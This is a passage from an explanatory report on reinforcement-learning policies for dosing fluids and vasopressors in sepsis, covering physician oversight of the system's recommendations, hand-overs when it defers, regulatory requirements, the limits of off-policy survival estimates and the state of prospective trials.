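A false stop usually does little harm, because the patient then gets the dose the physician would have chosen. "Safe" in this experiment meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a physician may have had a good reason to prefer another. But if the policy recommends better doses than physicians choose, stopping 29% of its safe recommendations gives up a large part of the benefit. The missed errors matter more, because each is an extreme dose that a physician was willing to allow.

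### Why physicians may catch fewer real errors

The unsafe doses in the simulation were easy to recognise. Unsafe vasopressor recommendations differed from the physician's final prescription by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.04 for safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice. The rate for ordinary errors should therefore be higher than 17%.

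The stop rate for safe doses gives an idea of how much higher. If an unsafe dose looks just like a safe one, physicians will presumably stop it 29% of the time, and 35 or 36 of the 50 unsafe doses in the 5% row would get through instead of eight or nine. Wrong advice can also be hard to reject in other fields. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

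The invented patient's dose increase from level 2 to level 5 is at least 0.37 µg/kg/min, so it is one of the obvious errors. A system that raised her dose by 0.05 µg/kg/min every four hours when she needed fluid instead would be harder to catch, because no single step would look wrong. The simulation could not test this because each physician made only one decision per patient.

Conditions on the simulated ward were also favourable. The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. They had also committed to their own dose before seeing the recommendation, so they had something to compare it with. On a real ward, a physician who has accepted 40 sound recommendations in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

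### Designing the hand-over

When a system defers, it should usually hide the policy's dose, because whatever triggered the deferral is also a reason to distrust that dose. When the system recommends a dose, it can have the physician enter one first, as in the simulation. That takes longer, so a unit might do it only for large dose changes.

The screen should give the reason for the deferral, because a physician should respond differently to a shortage of similar patients than to an outcome that depends mostly on chance. It should also show doses in µg/kg/min rather than as levels, since "level 5" hides the size of the increase. For the invented patient, a hand-over screen might look like this, with illustrative limits:

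| Item | Shown to the physician |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Noradrenaline dose, now 0.06 µg/kg/min |
| Reason | Too few similar patients to support any dose |
| Mean arterial pressure | 58 mmHg, target 65 |
| Lactate | 4.2 mmol/L, sample taken 3 hours ago |
| Missing | Fluid given before admission |
| Until you decide | Nurse adjusts noradrenaline towards 65 mmHg, up to 0.12 µg/kg/min |
| If you do not respond | System calls the senior physician after 10 minutes |

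The physicians in the eye-tracking study took an average of 5.4 minutes per scenario, including examining the mannequin and answering the researchers' questions. The doctors in the 2023 experiment took about 80 seconds per case at a computer. At those rates, the 61 daily deferrals in the earlier example of a 20-patient unit would take between 1.4 and 5.5 hours of physicians' time. Much of that time is not extra work, but the system should allow more than a few seconds for an answer and send the alert before the next dose is due.

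When the system defers, it must not stop the infusion, because the patient's blood pressure could collapse. Keeping the rate fixed is safer, but it would leave the hypothetical patient below her target until somebody arrived. A better default follows ordinary practice. Festor and colleagues note that intensive-care physicians rarely prescribe an hourly dose and usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output, letting the nurse adjust the drug within a range. If every patient has such an order before the system starts, the nurse can follow it until the physician arrives.

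The alert should go to the physician responsible for the patient, with a senior physician as backup. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior clinicians only if they have access to senior advice. But if juniors received all 61 deferrals and asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, the senior would get about 43 calls a day. The nurse also needs to know why the system deferred, both to treat the patient in the meantime and to avoid pressing the physician to accept a doubtful dose.

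For each deferral or override, the log should include the data the system had, the dose it would have given, whether the physician saw that dose before deciding, the dose the patient received, who made the decision, why, and how long it took. It should distinguish a changed dose from a rejected one. The log should also include unanswered alerts, because in those cases the backup failed.

### Offering several treatments instead of one

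A system can also leave part of the decision to the physician. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a way to learn set-valued policies, which list treatments with nearly the same expected outcome. The physician can then choose among them using factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

A treatment $a$ is on the list for state $s$ if

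$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

$V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, and $\zeta$ is the share of that value the designer is willing to give up. $Q^{\pi}$ is the value of the treatment if the physician picks the worst treatment on the list at every later step.

The pessimism about later steps is necessary because small losses accumulate. Suppose a designer allows any treatment worth at least 95% of the best one, assuming all later choices will be optimal. A physician who gives up 5% at each of 12 decisions over 48 hours would end up with 0.95¹², or 54%, of the best value. Tang and colleagues designed their rule to keep the total loss within 5%. They prove that it does if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative, but their sepsis model meets neither condition.

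Because death carries a reward of −100, the best treatment in a state can have a negative value, and even that treatment then falls below the cut-off. If it is worth −40, for example, the cut-off is 0.95 × −40 = −38. In such states, training falls back on the single best treatment, so the method offers no choice for patients who are more likely to die than survive.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 20,940 patients with sepsis, using 25 treatments. With $\zeta$ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one treatment on the list, often with similar volumes of fluid. Healthier states had longer lists, which the researchers attribute to treatment choice mattering less in stable patients. But the formula may account for part of this pattern. Ignoring discounting, a state worth 90 corresponds to 95% survival, and the margin of 4.5 points allows a loss of 2.25 percentage points of survival.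 In a state worth 10, with 55% survival, the margin allows a loss of only 0.25 percentage points.

Some of the lists would not help a physician. In some states, very high doses of both drugs counted as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference, but scarce data or confounding could produce the same result. If a system rates the two extremes as equally good, it should defer to the physician instead of displaying them as options.

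Any errors in the Q-values also affect the list. In the earlier example, the estimated values of vasopressor levels 2 to 5 for the invented patient were 20, 12, 23 and 35. If a policy used these as its Q-values, a 5% margin would set the cut-off at 33.25, and the list would contain only level 5. Level 4 would appear only if the margin were raised to about 35%. A builder should therefore remove doses with too few records before making the list.

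### Learning from overrides

A log of overrides could also improve the policy. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each override as a preference for another treatment, expressed by a clinician who knew the patient. The idea comes from training language models on human ratings. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, designed the method for chronic diseases such as heart failure and had not yet reported any test of its predictions.

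Their proposal distinguishes five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different response. The examples here are adapted to intensive care:

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The family has chosen comfort care, but the record does not show it | Add the missing information to the patient state |
| Judgement | The physician considers the dose too high | Update the estimated value of the dose |
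| Workflow | No infusion pump is free | Leave the override out of training |
| Protocol | The unit requires senior approval above a certain dose | Add the rule to the system |
| Capability | A junior physician has never given such a high dose | Offer support, and leave the dose's value alone |

If a system treats all five as judgements, it can learn to avoid a correct treatment that many clinicians lack the experience to give. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they give more weight to clinicians with greater skill in the relevant area. The weight is $\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$, where $\kappa$ rates that skill from 0 to 1.

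Weighting votes by skill corrects a mistaken majority only if the less skilled clinicians' votes have low enough weights, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a skill rating of 0.2 and reject a correct recommendation, while the other 15 have a rating of 0.9 and accept it. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\beta_1=1$, the weights are 0.3 and 1.0, so acceptance wins by 15 to 10.5. With $\beta_0=0.5$, the weights are 0.7 and 1.4, and rejection wins by 24.5 to 21.

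The skill ratings are also partly circular, because the method estimates a clinician's skill from how well the current model predicts that clinician's decisions. A physician who correctly rejects the model's vasopressor doses may therefore get a low rating, which gives those rejections less weight. Singh and colleagues propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes, but they acknowledge that this requires separating the effect of treatment from the severity of illness. In sepsis, confounding between the two also made the original policy unreliable.

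A system that learns from clinicians can also learn their mistakes. If experienced physicians in a unit share a bad habit, the weighting strengthens it. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, nobody can accept or reject it, so a mistake in dropping it will never appear in the log. Singh and colleagues advise occasionally bringing back such recommendations on test cases.

The Imperial College results suggest how misleading raw overrides could be, since most stops would concern safe doses and some extreme doses would be logged as accepted. Until someone has tested a better method, it is safer to use the override log to select cases for a panel of experts to review, and to keep the policy fixed between reviews.

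### What regulators require

In the United States, decision-support software that meets four criteria is not legally a medical device and so is not regulated as one. The Food and Drug Administration interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A sepsis-dosing system is likely to fail at least one of them.

The third criterion is that the software supports a clinician's judgement without directing it. According to the FDA, a specific treatment directive fails but a prioritised list of options can pass, which favours a set-valued policy over one that recommends a single dose. The fourth is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA considers software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to fail this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. A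 vasopressor decision in septic shock seems to fit that description whether the software shows one dose or five, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

Deferring every difficult decision would not necessarily avoid regulation. The FDA's examples of medical devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The agency also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

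The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight more directly. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and decide not to use it. activeMind.legal reproduces the rest of the list, which adds the ability to override or reverse the output and to halt the system "in a safe state". For a noradrenaline infusion, a safe state means continuing treatment under a physician's order. According to the online guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 requires whoever deploys the system, in this case the hospital, to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

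These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. A July 2026 amendment delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in such devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate equally protective product rules.

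The AI Act does not specify how many bad recommendations an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. A hospital could set its own standard by running simulations like Festor and colleagues', with subtle errors as well as extreme ones, and measuring how many unsafe and how many safe doses its physicians stop.

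## Estimating survival and value for a policy that defers

A simulation can measure how many bad doses physicians stop, but not whether the system makes patients more likely to survive. Almost every published survival figure for a learned sepsis policy comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients whom physicians treated without the policy to estimate how it would perform.

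### Reweighting the recorded patients

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from the patients who happened to receive the treatments it recommends. Each patient gets a weight, which is the probability of the recorded treatments under the new policy $\pi$ divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$T$ is the number of decisions. The estimate is the average, over all patients, of the weight times the return.

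This example uses the 240 recorded patients who resemble the hypothetical woman with a SOFA score of 9, and assumes there is only one decision to make. Clinicians gave 31 of them (12.9%) the highest noradrenaline level, and 21 of the 31 survived. A policy that always gives the highest level chooses it with probability 1, so each of the 31 has a weight of 1/0.129, or 7.7, and the other 209 have a weight of 0. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the policy's estimated value is 35, the average return of the 31. Using those patients to represent all 240 is justified only if they were neither sicker nor healthier than the rest.

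Over several decisions the ratios multiply, and a few patients can end up with enormous weights. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but adds a bias that shrinks as the data grow. The effective sample size shows how much information is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

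If 1,000 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 500, the effective sample size is about 9.

### Doubly robust estimation

An evaluator can instead train a model to predict the return of each treatment. This needs no matching patients, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the records that match the policy. Working backwards from the last decision, it calculates

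$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big[r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The hats mark the model's predictions, and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for a single decision. Suppose the model predicts a value of 50 for the highest noradrenaline level. The 31 patients who received it averaged 35, so the correction lowers the estimate from 50 to 35.

Given enough data, the result is right if either the model or the estimate of the clinicians' policy is right. Either way, the records must contain everything that influenced treatment and survival. When the recorded treatment differs from the recommended one, $\rho_t$ is 0 and the correction disappears. If the policy and the clinicians agree on 30% of decisions, 70% of patients get no correction from the first decision onwards, and their estimate is the model's prediction.

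Zhao recommends reporting estimates from at least two kinds of estimator, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions that lack reliable support in the data. Agreement between the estimates is a useful diagnostic, but the estimators may all share a false assumption.

Evaluations can differ even on whether to treat patients at all. The no-drug policy that Drudi and colleagues tested scored far above the clinicians. *Learning from the Unseen* applied an estimator that allows for hidden actions to 500 stays from the same database, and found that never giving intravenous fluid was the worst of three policies, with an estimated outcome of 68.6 compared with 62.1 for always giving fluid (lower is better). The two studies measured different outcomes and covered different drugs, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a builder who relied on only one of them could draw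 the wrong conclusion about withholding treatment.

### Turning a return into a survival rate

A return of 23.63 means little to a physician, so Wu and colleagues converted the returns for WD3QNE into survival rates. They first estimated each policy's return with a doubly robust method. Separately, they used the clinicians' recorded treatments to estimate expected returns for the patients in the database. They then grouped these returns by whole number and calculated the share of patients in each group who had survived:

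$$S(v)=\frac{\text{survivors with an expected return of }v}{\text{all patients with an expected return of }v}$$

A policy's estimated survival rate is the observed rate among recorded patients with a similar return. By this method, estimated survival is 97.81% under WD3QNE and 83.26% under the clinicians, a gain of 14.6 percentage points. Mortality would fall from 16.7% to 2.2%, a reduction of 87%.

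No patient experienced this gain. The recorded patients with the highest expected returns were treated by clinicians and were probably among the least ill. The lookup shows that such patients usually live, but not that WD3QNE's doses could make a sicker patient as likely to survive.

The lookup's 83.26% survival estimate for the clinicians can be checked against their patients' actual survival. In the full cohort, 13,855 of 17,083 patients (81.1%) survived, about two percentage points below the estimate. Some of the difference may be chance, since the test set held only a tenth of the data.

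WD3QNE's return is also close to the maximum the reward allows. Survival earns 24 and death earns −24, so without discounting and the small rewards for SOFA changes, a return of 23.63 would imply that 99.2% of patients survive for 90 days. Within that time, some patients with sepsis die of cancer or another disease that no dose of fluid or noradrenaline can treat.

### Where the 14.6 points come from

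Wu and colleagues also report results for simpler versions of the network, which makes it possible to split up the gain:

| Policy | Estimated survival | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 83.26% | |
| D3QN, 45 patient features | 89.35% | +6.09 |
| D3QN, 37 patient features | 96.48% | +7.13 |
| With the mixed target (WD3QN) | 97.49% | +1.01 |
| With clinician expertise in mild illness (WD3QNE) | 97.81% | +0.32 |

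Clinician expertise, the part of WD3QNE that makes it relevant to human oversight, contributed least to the gain in survival. In a test on 1,500 patients from other hospitals, it raised survival by 1.21 points, from 94.62% to 95.83%. Dropping eight features from the same network added about seven points, nearly half of the total gain.

Most of those seven points come from converting returns to survival rates. Each feature set has its own lookup curve, so the same return can correspond to different survival rates. With 45 features, D3QN's return of 21.52 corresponded to a survival rate of 89.35%. With 37 features, a similar network called DDQN had a lower return, 20.20, but a higher survival rate, 93.59%.

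The effect is clearest for DDQN. Removing the eight features changed its return only from 20.17 to 20.20, but its survival rate rose from 88.33% to 93.59%. For D3QN, the other 37-feature results suggest that a return of 21.52 would have given about 95.3% survival on the newer curve. If so, the change of curve accounts for about six of the seven points D3QN gained, and a better policy accounts for about one.

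The reported 14.6-point survival gain over clinicians is just as sensitive to how returns are converted to survival. If the three 45-feature results are extended in a straight line, WD3QNE's return of 23.63 would correspond to an estimated survival of roughly 91%, about 8 points above the clinicians. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows why an evaluator should compare returns first and, if a survival figure is needed, use the same conversion curve for every policy.

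WD3QNE's survival rate has a published standard deviation of 0.12 points, which reflects variation over 30 runs of the algorithm but not the variation expected with different patients. Even a directly observed survival rate of 83% in about 1,700 test patients has a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points. Testing two policies on the same patients cancels some of that error, but a difference of 0.32 points is still weak evidence that clinician expertise helped.

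Wu and colleagues also selected patients with fewer missing values for the external test. They reported no figure for those patients' clinicians, so the test cannot show a gain over usual care. The outcome was death in hospital, whereas the main test used death within 90 days. Even so, the external survival rates fall on almost the same curve as the main 37-feature results (a return of 20.74 gives 94.27% in one, and 20.92 gives 94.29% in the other). This suggests that Wu and colleagues used the Boston curve for 90-day survival to convert the external returns, which were based on hospital deaths.

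Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) reported a much smaller gain from the same Boston database in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*. They avoided importance sampling because records rarely contain enough exact matches to a recommended sequence of treatments. Instead, they built a simulator from the recorded transitions, and recovery rose by just over 3% compared with clinicians. The policies differ, so the evaluation method may not explain the whole gap between 3 and 14.6. A simulator built from records also inherits any confounding in them.

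*Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Cheng, Chen and Wang, 2026) adjusted for recorded confounders and found better survival among patients whose early treatment agreed with its policy. It reports this result as only an "exploratory signal".

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, drew similar criticism. Russell Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that its evaluation was unreliable, and Komorowski and colleagues answered them point by point.

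Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that evaluating such a policy with importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug, so only the healthiest remain. They argued that the AI Clinician's score does not have this problem, because a bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led the system to recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

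This reply explains the no-drug result but does not show that the AI Clinician's own score is unbiased. The algorithm learned its doses from a model of how patients move between states, and the developers used importance sampling afterwards to score the finished policies. A policy can therefore recommend a lot of vasopressor and still get a score that depends mainly on healthier patients. The developers also used that score to choose one policy out of 500, so any bias in it could have affected the choice. The effective sample size and the severity of illness among the patients with the largest weights would show how serious the problem is.

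Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger point about the critics' data. Jeter and colleagues used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, which leaves out the decision whether to start a drug. But Drudi and colleagues later obtained the same no-drug result with far more ICU stays, so the small sample cannot fully explain it.

The critics also asked whether the AI Clinician's model of the disease fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' treatments and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This shows that the model can reproduce mortality under usual care, but it does not test the model's predictions for doses that clinicians rarely gave.

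The two sides were closer on other points. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, that their estimator can be biased, and that its confidence interval may be too. A hospital would want the system for decisions where the policy and the clinicians differ, but they wrote that little can be inferred about those decisions.

The 2018 article also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, an earlier paper that three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write, shows the same pattern even for worthless policies.

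### Following individual patients through the model

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for errors that an average would hide. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on 20,090 admissions and selected patients for whom the policy was unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome unusually good. They then used the model to simulate each patient's course under the policy and compared it with the medical notes.

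In one state where most measurements were normal, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. The state occurred 632 times in the training data, and clinicians chose the recommended treatment only six times.

A patient in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and physicians had already reduced or stopped both drugs. The policy would have restarted them, which could have caused fluid to build up in her lungs. In two of the model's five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Physicians would wean a patient off the drug and monitor her before discharging her from intensive care.

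The second patient had pneumonia, chronic lung disease and advanced lung cancer, and died of respiratory failure. In all five simulated courses, the patient was alive after 90 days. A model that predicts that fluid and vasopressors will prevent such a death will overstate the value of almost any policy.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest treatments that clinicians almost never gave, but Ji and colleagues found 15 states in which the recommended treatment made up at most 1% of recorded treatments. A rule that requires 50 similar records, like the one in Decision Points RL, would have deferred to the clinician for the bypass patient.

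### A simulated trial of longer time steps

Off-policy evaluation can also fail because of how researchers prepare the records. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested binning, the common practice of dividing each stay into equal time steps.

The researchers first examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When blood sugar was too high, nurses or physicians typically raised the insulin within 14 minutes, so the measurement and the response often fell in the same time step. To keep a treatment's effects out of the state that led to it, the researchers paired each treatment with measurements from the previous step. With this pairing, in more than 70% of cases where staff had reacted to an abnormal reading, the reading appeared to come after the treatment. This was true even with one-hour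 steps, and the share rose with longer ones.

Frost and colleagues then ran a trial in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The trial used 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A competent but imperfect algorithm stood in for the clinician and adjusted the insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. Three learning algorithms trained on its records, either with the original timing or after resampling, and then treated the test patients.

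| Training records | Performance in the simulator | Retrospective estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Clearly better than the simulated clinician for the two algorithms that learn values | Reasonably accurate |
| Two-hour steps | No better than the simulated clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour steps | Worse than the simulated clinician for all three algorithms | Far too high |

Policies trained on records binned into four-hour steps did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Retrospective estimates of the binned policies' returns were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the returns those policies achieved. The estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation, which applies the Bellman update to the records with the new policy's choice as the next treatment. Because the evaluation used the same binned records as the training, it repeated the errors in those records.

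Hidden severity of illness cannot explain this failure, because the simulated clinician saw only the measurements that went into the records. Real sepsis records have confounding as well as binning, and the effect may differ in size there. Frost and colleagues note that their simulator has few measurements, which may make it more sensitive to binning, and that real clinicians do not choose their timing at random.

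They recommend keeping the original decision times and discounting by elapsed time, so that a reward after an interval $\Delta t$ counts $\gamma^{\Delta t}$ times as much as an immediate one. This suits a system that defers, since a physician who takes over may change the dose after five minutes and again after twenty.

### Why deferral makes evaluation easier

Importance sampling works badly for a policy that makes every decision, because few patients received all the recommended treatments. Suppose a stay has 20 decisions and clinicians gave the recommended treatment 30% of the time, independently at each one. The share of patients who received the recommended treatment at all 20 decisions is 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion.

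A policy that defers needs far fewer matches. When the clinician decides, the recorded treatment has the same probability under both policies, so the ratio for that decision is 1 and drops out of the weight. Only the decisions at which the system recommends a dose have to match. The table applies this to a database of 17,083 patients, the size of the one that Wu and colleagues used:

| Recommendations in 20 decisions | Share of patients who match | Number of patients | 95% margin on a survival rate of 80% |
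|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5,125 | ±1.1 points |
| 2 | 9% | 1,537 | ±2.0 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 461 | ±3.7 points |
| 5 | 0.24% | 42 | ±12 points |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0 | No estimate |

Decision Points RL made fewer than three recommendations per patient in the hypotension experiment, so an evaluator would still have hundreds of matching patients in a database of this size. In practice, agreement at one decision depends partly on agreement at others. A stable patient who needs no drugs may match a cautious policy all day, and the matching group then contains too many healthy people. An evaluator should compare how ill patients are in the matching group and in the whole cohort.

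Deferral also limits how much a policy can help patients. A system that changes one decision in 20 might raise survival by half a percentage point, which is less than the margin of error even with 5,125 matching patients. The estimate is more trustworthy than one for a policy that always acts, but it may well be too imprecise to show a benefit.

### What physicians do after a hand-over

The ratio for a deferred decision is 1 only if physicians treat patients after a hand-over as physicians did in the records. The physicians in the records had followed their patients without interruption and had seen no advice from a machine. A physician who takes over from a deferring system may arrive late, remember the last recommended dose, or have paid less attention while the system was in charge.

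The Imperial College simulation gives reason for doubt, since physicians' own doses changed after unsafe advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines such effects in more detail by placing critical-care physicians' choices on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses and separating the plans the AI mentioned from adjacent plans and from all others. An adjacent dose would be logged as an override because the physician did not follow the advice, but the advice may still have determined which doses the physician considered.

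A small change in clinicians' behaviour can cancel the estimated benefit. Suppose survival estimated from the records is 80% under clinicians and 81% under a policy that makes one recommendation and then defers. If late or distracted responses lower survival by one percentage point, the policy has no benefit. The estimate can also be too low, because an alert may bring a physician to the bedside sooner than usual.

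Records cannot show how well physicians would perform after a hand-over from the policy, but an evaluator can calculate how much worse they would have to perform before the policy did harm. If a decline of a fraction of a percentage point would be enough, the estimate does not justify using the system. A favorable estimate for a policy that defers 95% of the time mostly reflects the results of ordinary care.

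### Prospective studies

Answering the remaining questions requires studies that follow new patients, and these are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from health records, published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied on retrospective evaluation alone, two used a simulator, and three tested a policy in people. None of the three human trials took place in intensive care; they covered type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery.

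The AI Clinician has come closest for sepsis. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced the retrospective results and reported that the researchers hoped to try the system in British intensive-care units. NHS England's *AI in Health and Care Award winners* lists public funding for the system's clinical validation, under phase 2 of a four-phase programme. According to NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations*, phase 2 covers further development and clinical validation, and real-world deployment starts in phase 3. The programme ended in 2024.

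Validation of the AI Clinician began with the XP1 study, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, without showing its results to the physicians on duty, and then to display the recommendations to clinicians. Decentrialz's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* lists dates of March 2022 to August 2024 and an expected enrolment of 15 patients. Fifteen patients are enough to find technical faults and some obviously bad doses, but far too few to measure survival.

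Its successor, XP2, is meant to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants, patients and doctors combined, and in early 2026 still listed the study as not yet enrolling. Only senior doctors can take part, so the results may not apply to junior doctors, who asked for a second opinion much more often in the simulation.

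MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the questions for each recommendation: whether the dose seems appropriate, too high or too low; whether the doctor will change the prescription; and whether the doctor would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. Physicians in the simulated ward answered the last question too, so XP2 could show whether they would stop doses as often for real patients. XP2 is a feasibility study and will not show whether the system saves lives, which the investigators plan to test in a large randomised trial.

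As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results from XP1, XP2 or any other silent-mode or randomised study of a learned dosing policy in intensive care.

### Tests from records to trial

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six rungs, each of which depends on the ones below it. The questions in the table follow Zhao, and the tests adapt them to a policy that defers:

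| Rung | Question | Test for a deferring policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the learning problem match the clinical one? | Physicians approve the trigger, the default treatment during a hand-over and the decision times |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Every recommended dose has enough similar patients, and physicians find no missing reason for the choice of treatment |
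| Estimation | Does the policy improve outcomes? | Two kinds of estimator favour it over deferring every decision |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The benefit remains in other hospitals, in later years and with less effective care after hand-overs |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | A silent trial comes first, then supervised use, then a controlled trial |
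| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | The hospital tracks deferrals, overrides, unanswered alerts and outcomes, and can withdraw the system |

The main comparison for a deferring policy is with one that defers every time, since that is ordinary care. The evaluation should also score a policy that never treats anyone. If that policy scores best, the evaluation is faulty and the other scores can't be trusted. Comparing the deferring policy with one that defers equally often but at random shows whether it defers on the right decisions. All of these comparisons must use data from patients not included in training or tuning.

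Stress tests should cover how a policy responds to changed measurements as well as its average value. Ren and Liao tested how doses change with lactate and ran two more checks of this kind. One added random noise to creatinine, which should hardly affect the dose. The other lowered blood pressure, alone and then with rising heart rate and lactate. The vasopressor dose should increase more steeply in the second case, but the network with the higher estimated value responded almost identically in both cases. On patients from a newer database, it gave less vasopressor when all three signs got worse than when only blood pressure fell.

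A silent trial then runs the system on current patients without showing anyone the output. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they show how a model behaves under new conditions without affecting care. For a deferring policy, a silent trial can measure how often the trigger fires, whether it fires before a patient deteriorates, how often missing values cause a hand-over and how large the recommended dose changes are. It cannot test how physicians respond to a hand-over, because they never receive one. Testing their response requires supervised use, in which a physician approves every dose.

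Measuring a policy's effect on survival requires a randomised trial, and the smaller the effect, the more patients the trial needs. If WD3QNE really raised survival from 83.26% to 97.81%, a trial with about 60 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A rise from 81% to 83% is more plausible for a system that changes a few doses, and detecting it with the same probability would require about 5,800 patients per group.

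The trial should compare ordinary care with the whole system, including hand-overs, overrides and delays, and analyse every patient in the group to which they were randomised, whether or not the physicians followed the advice. Physicians who learn what the system tends to recommend may apply it to patients in the other group, so randomising whole units or periods of time is safer, though it requires more patients. A third group, in which physicians receive the alerts but no recommended doses, would show whether any benefit comes from the learned doses or from calling a physician to the bedside.
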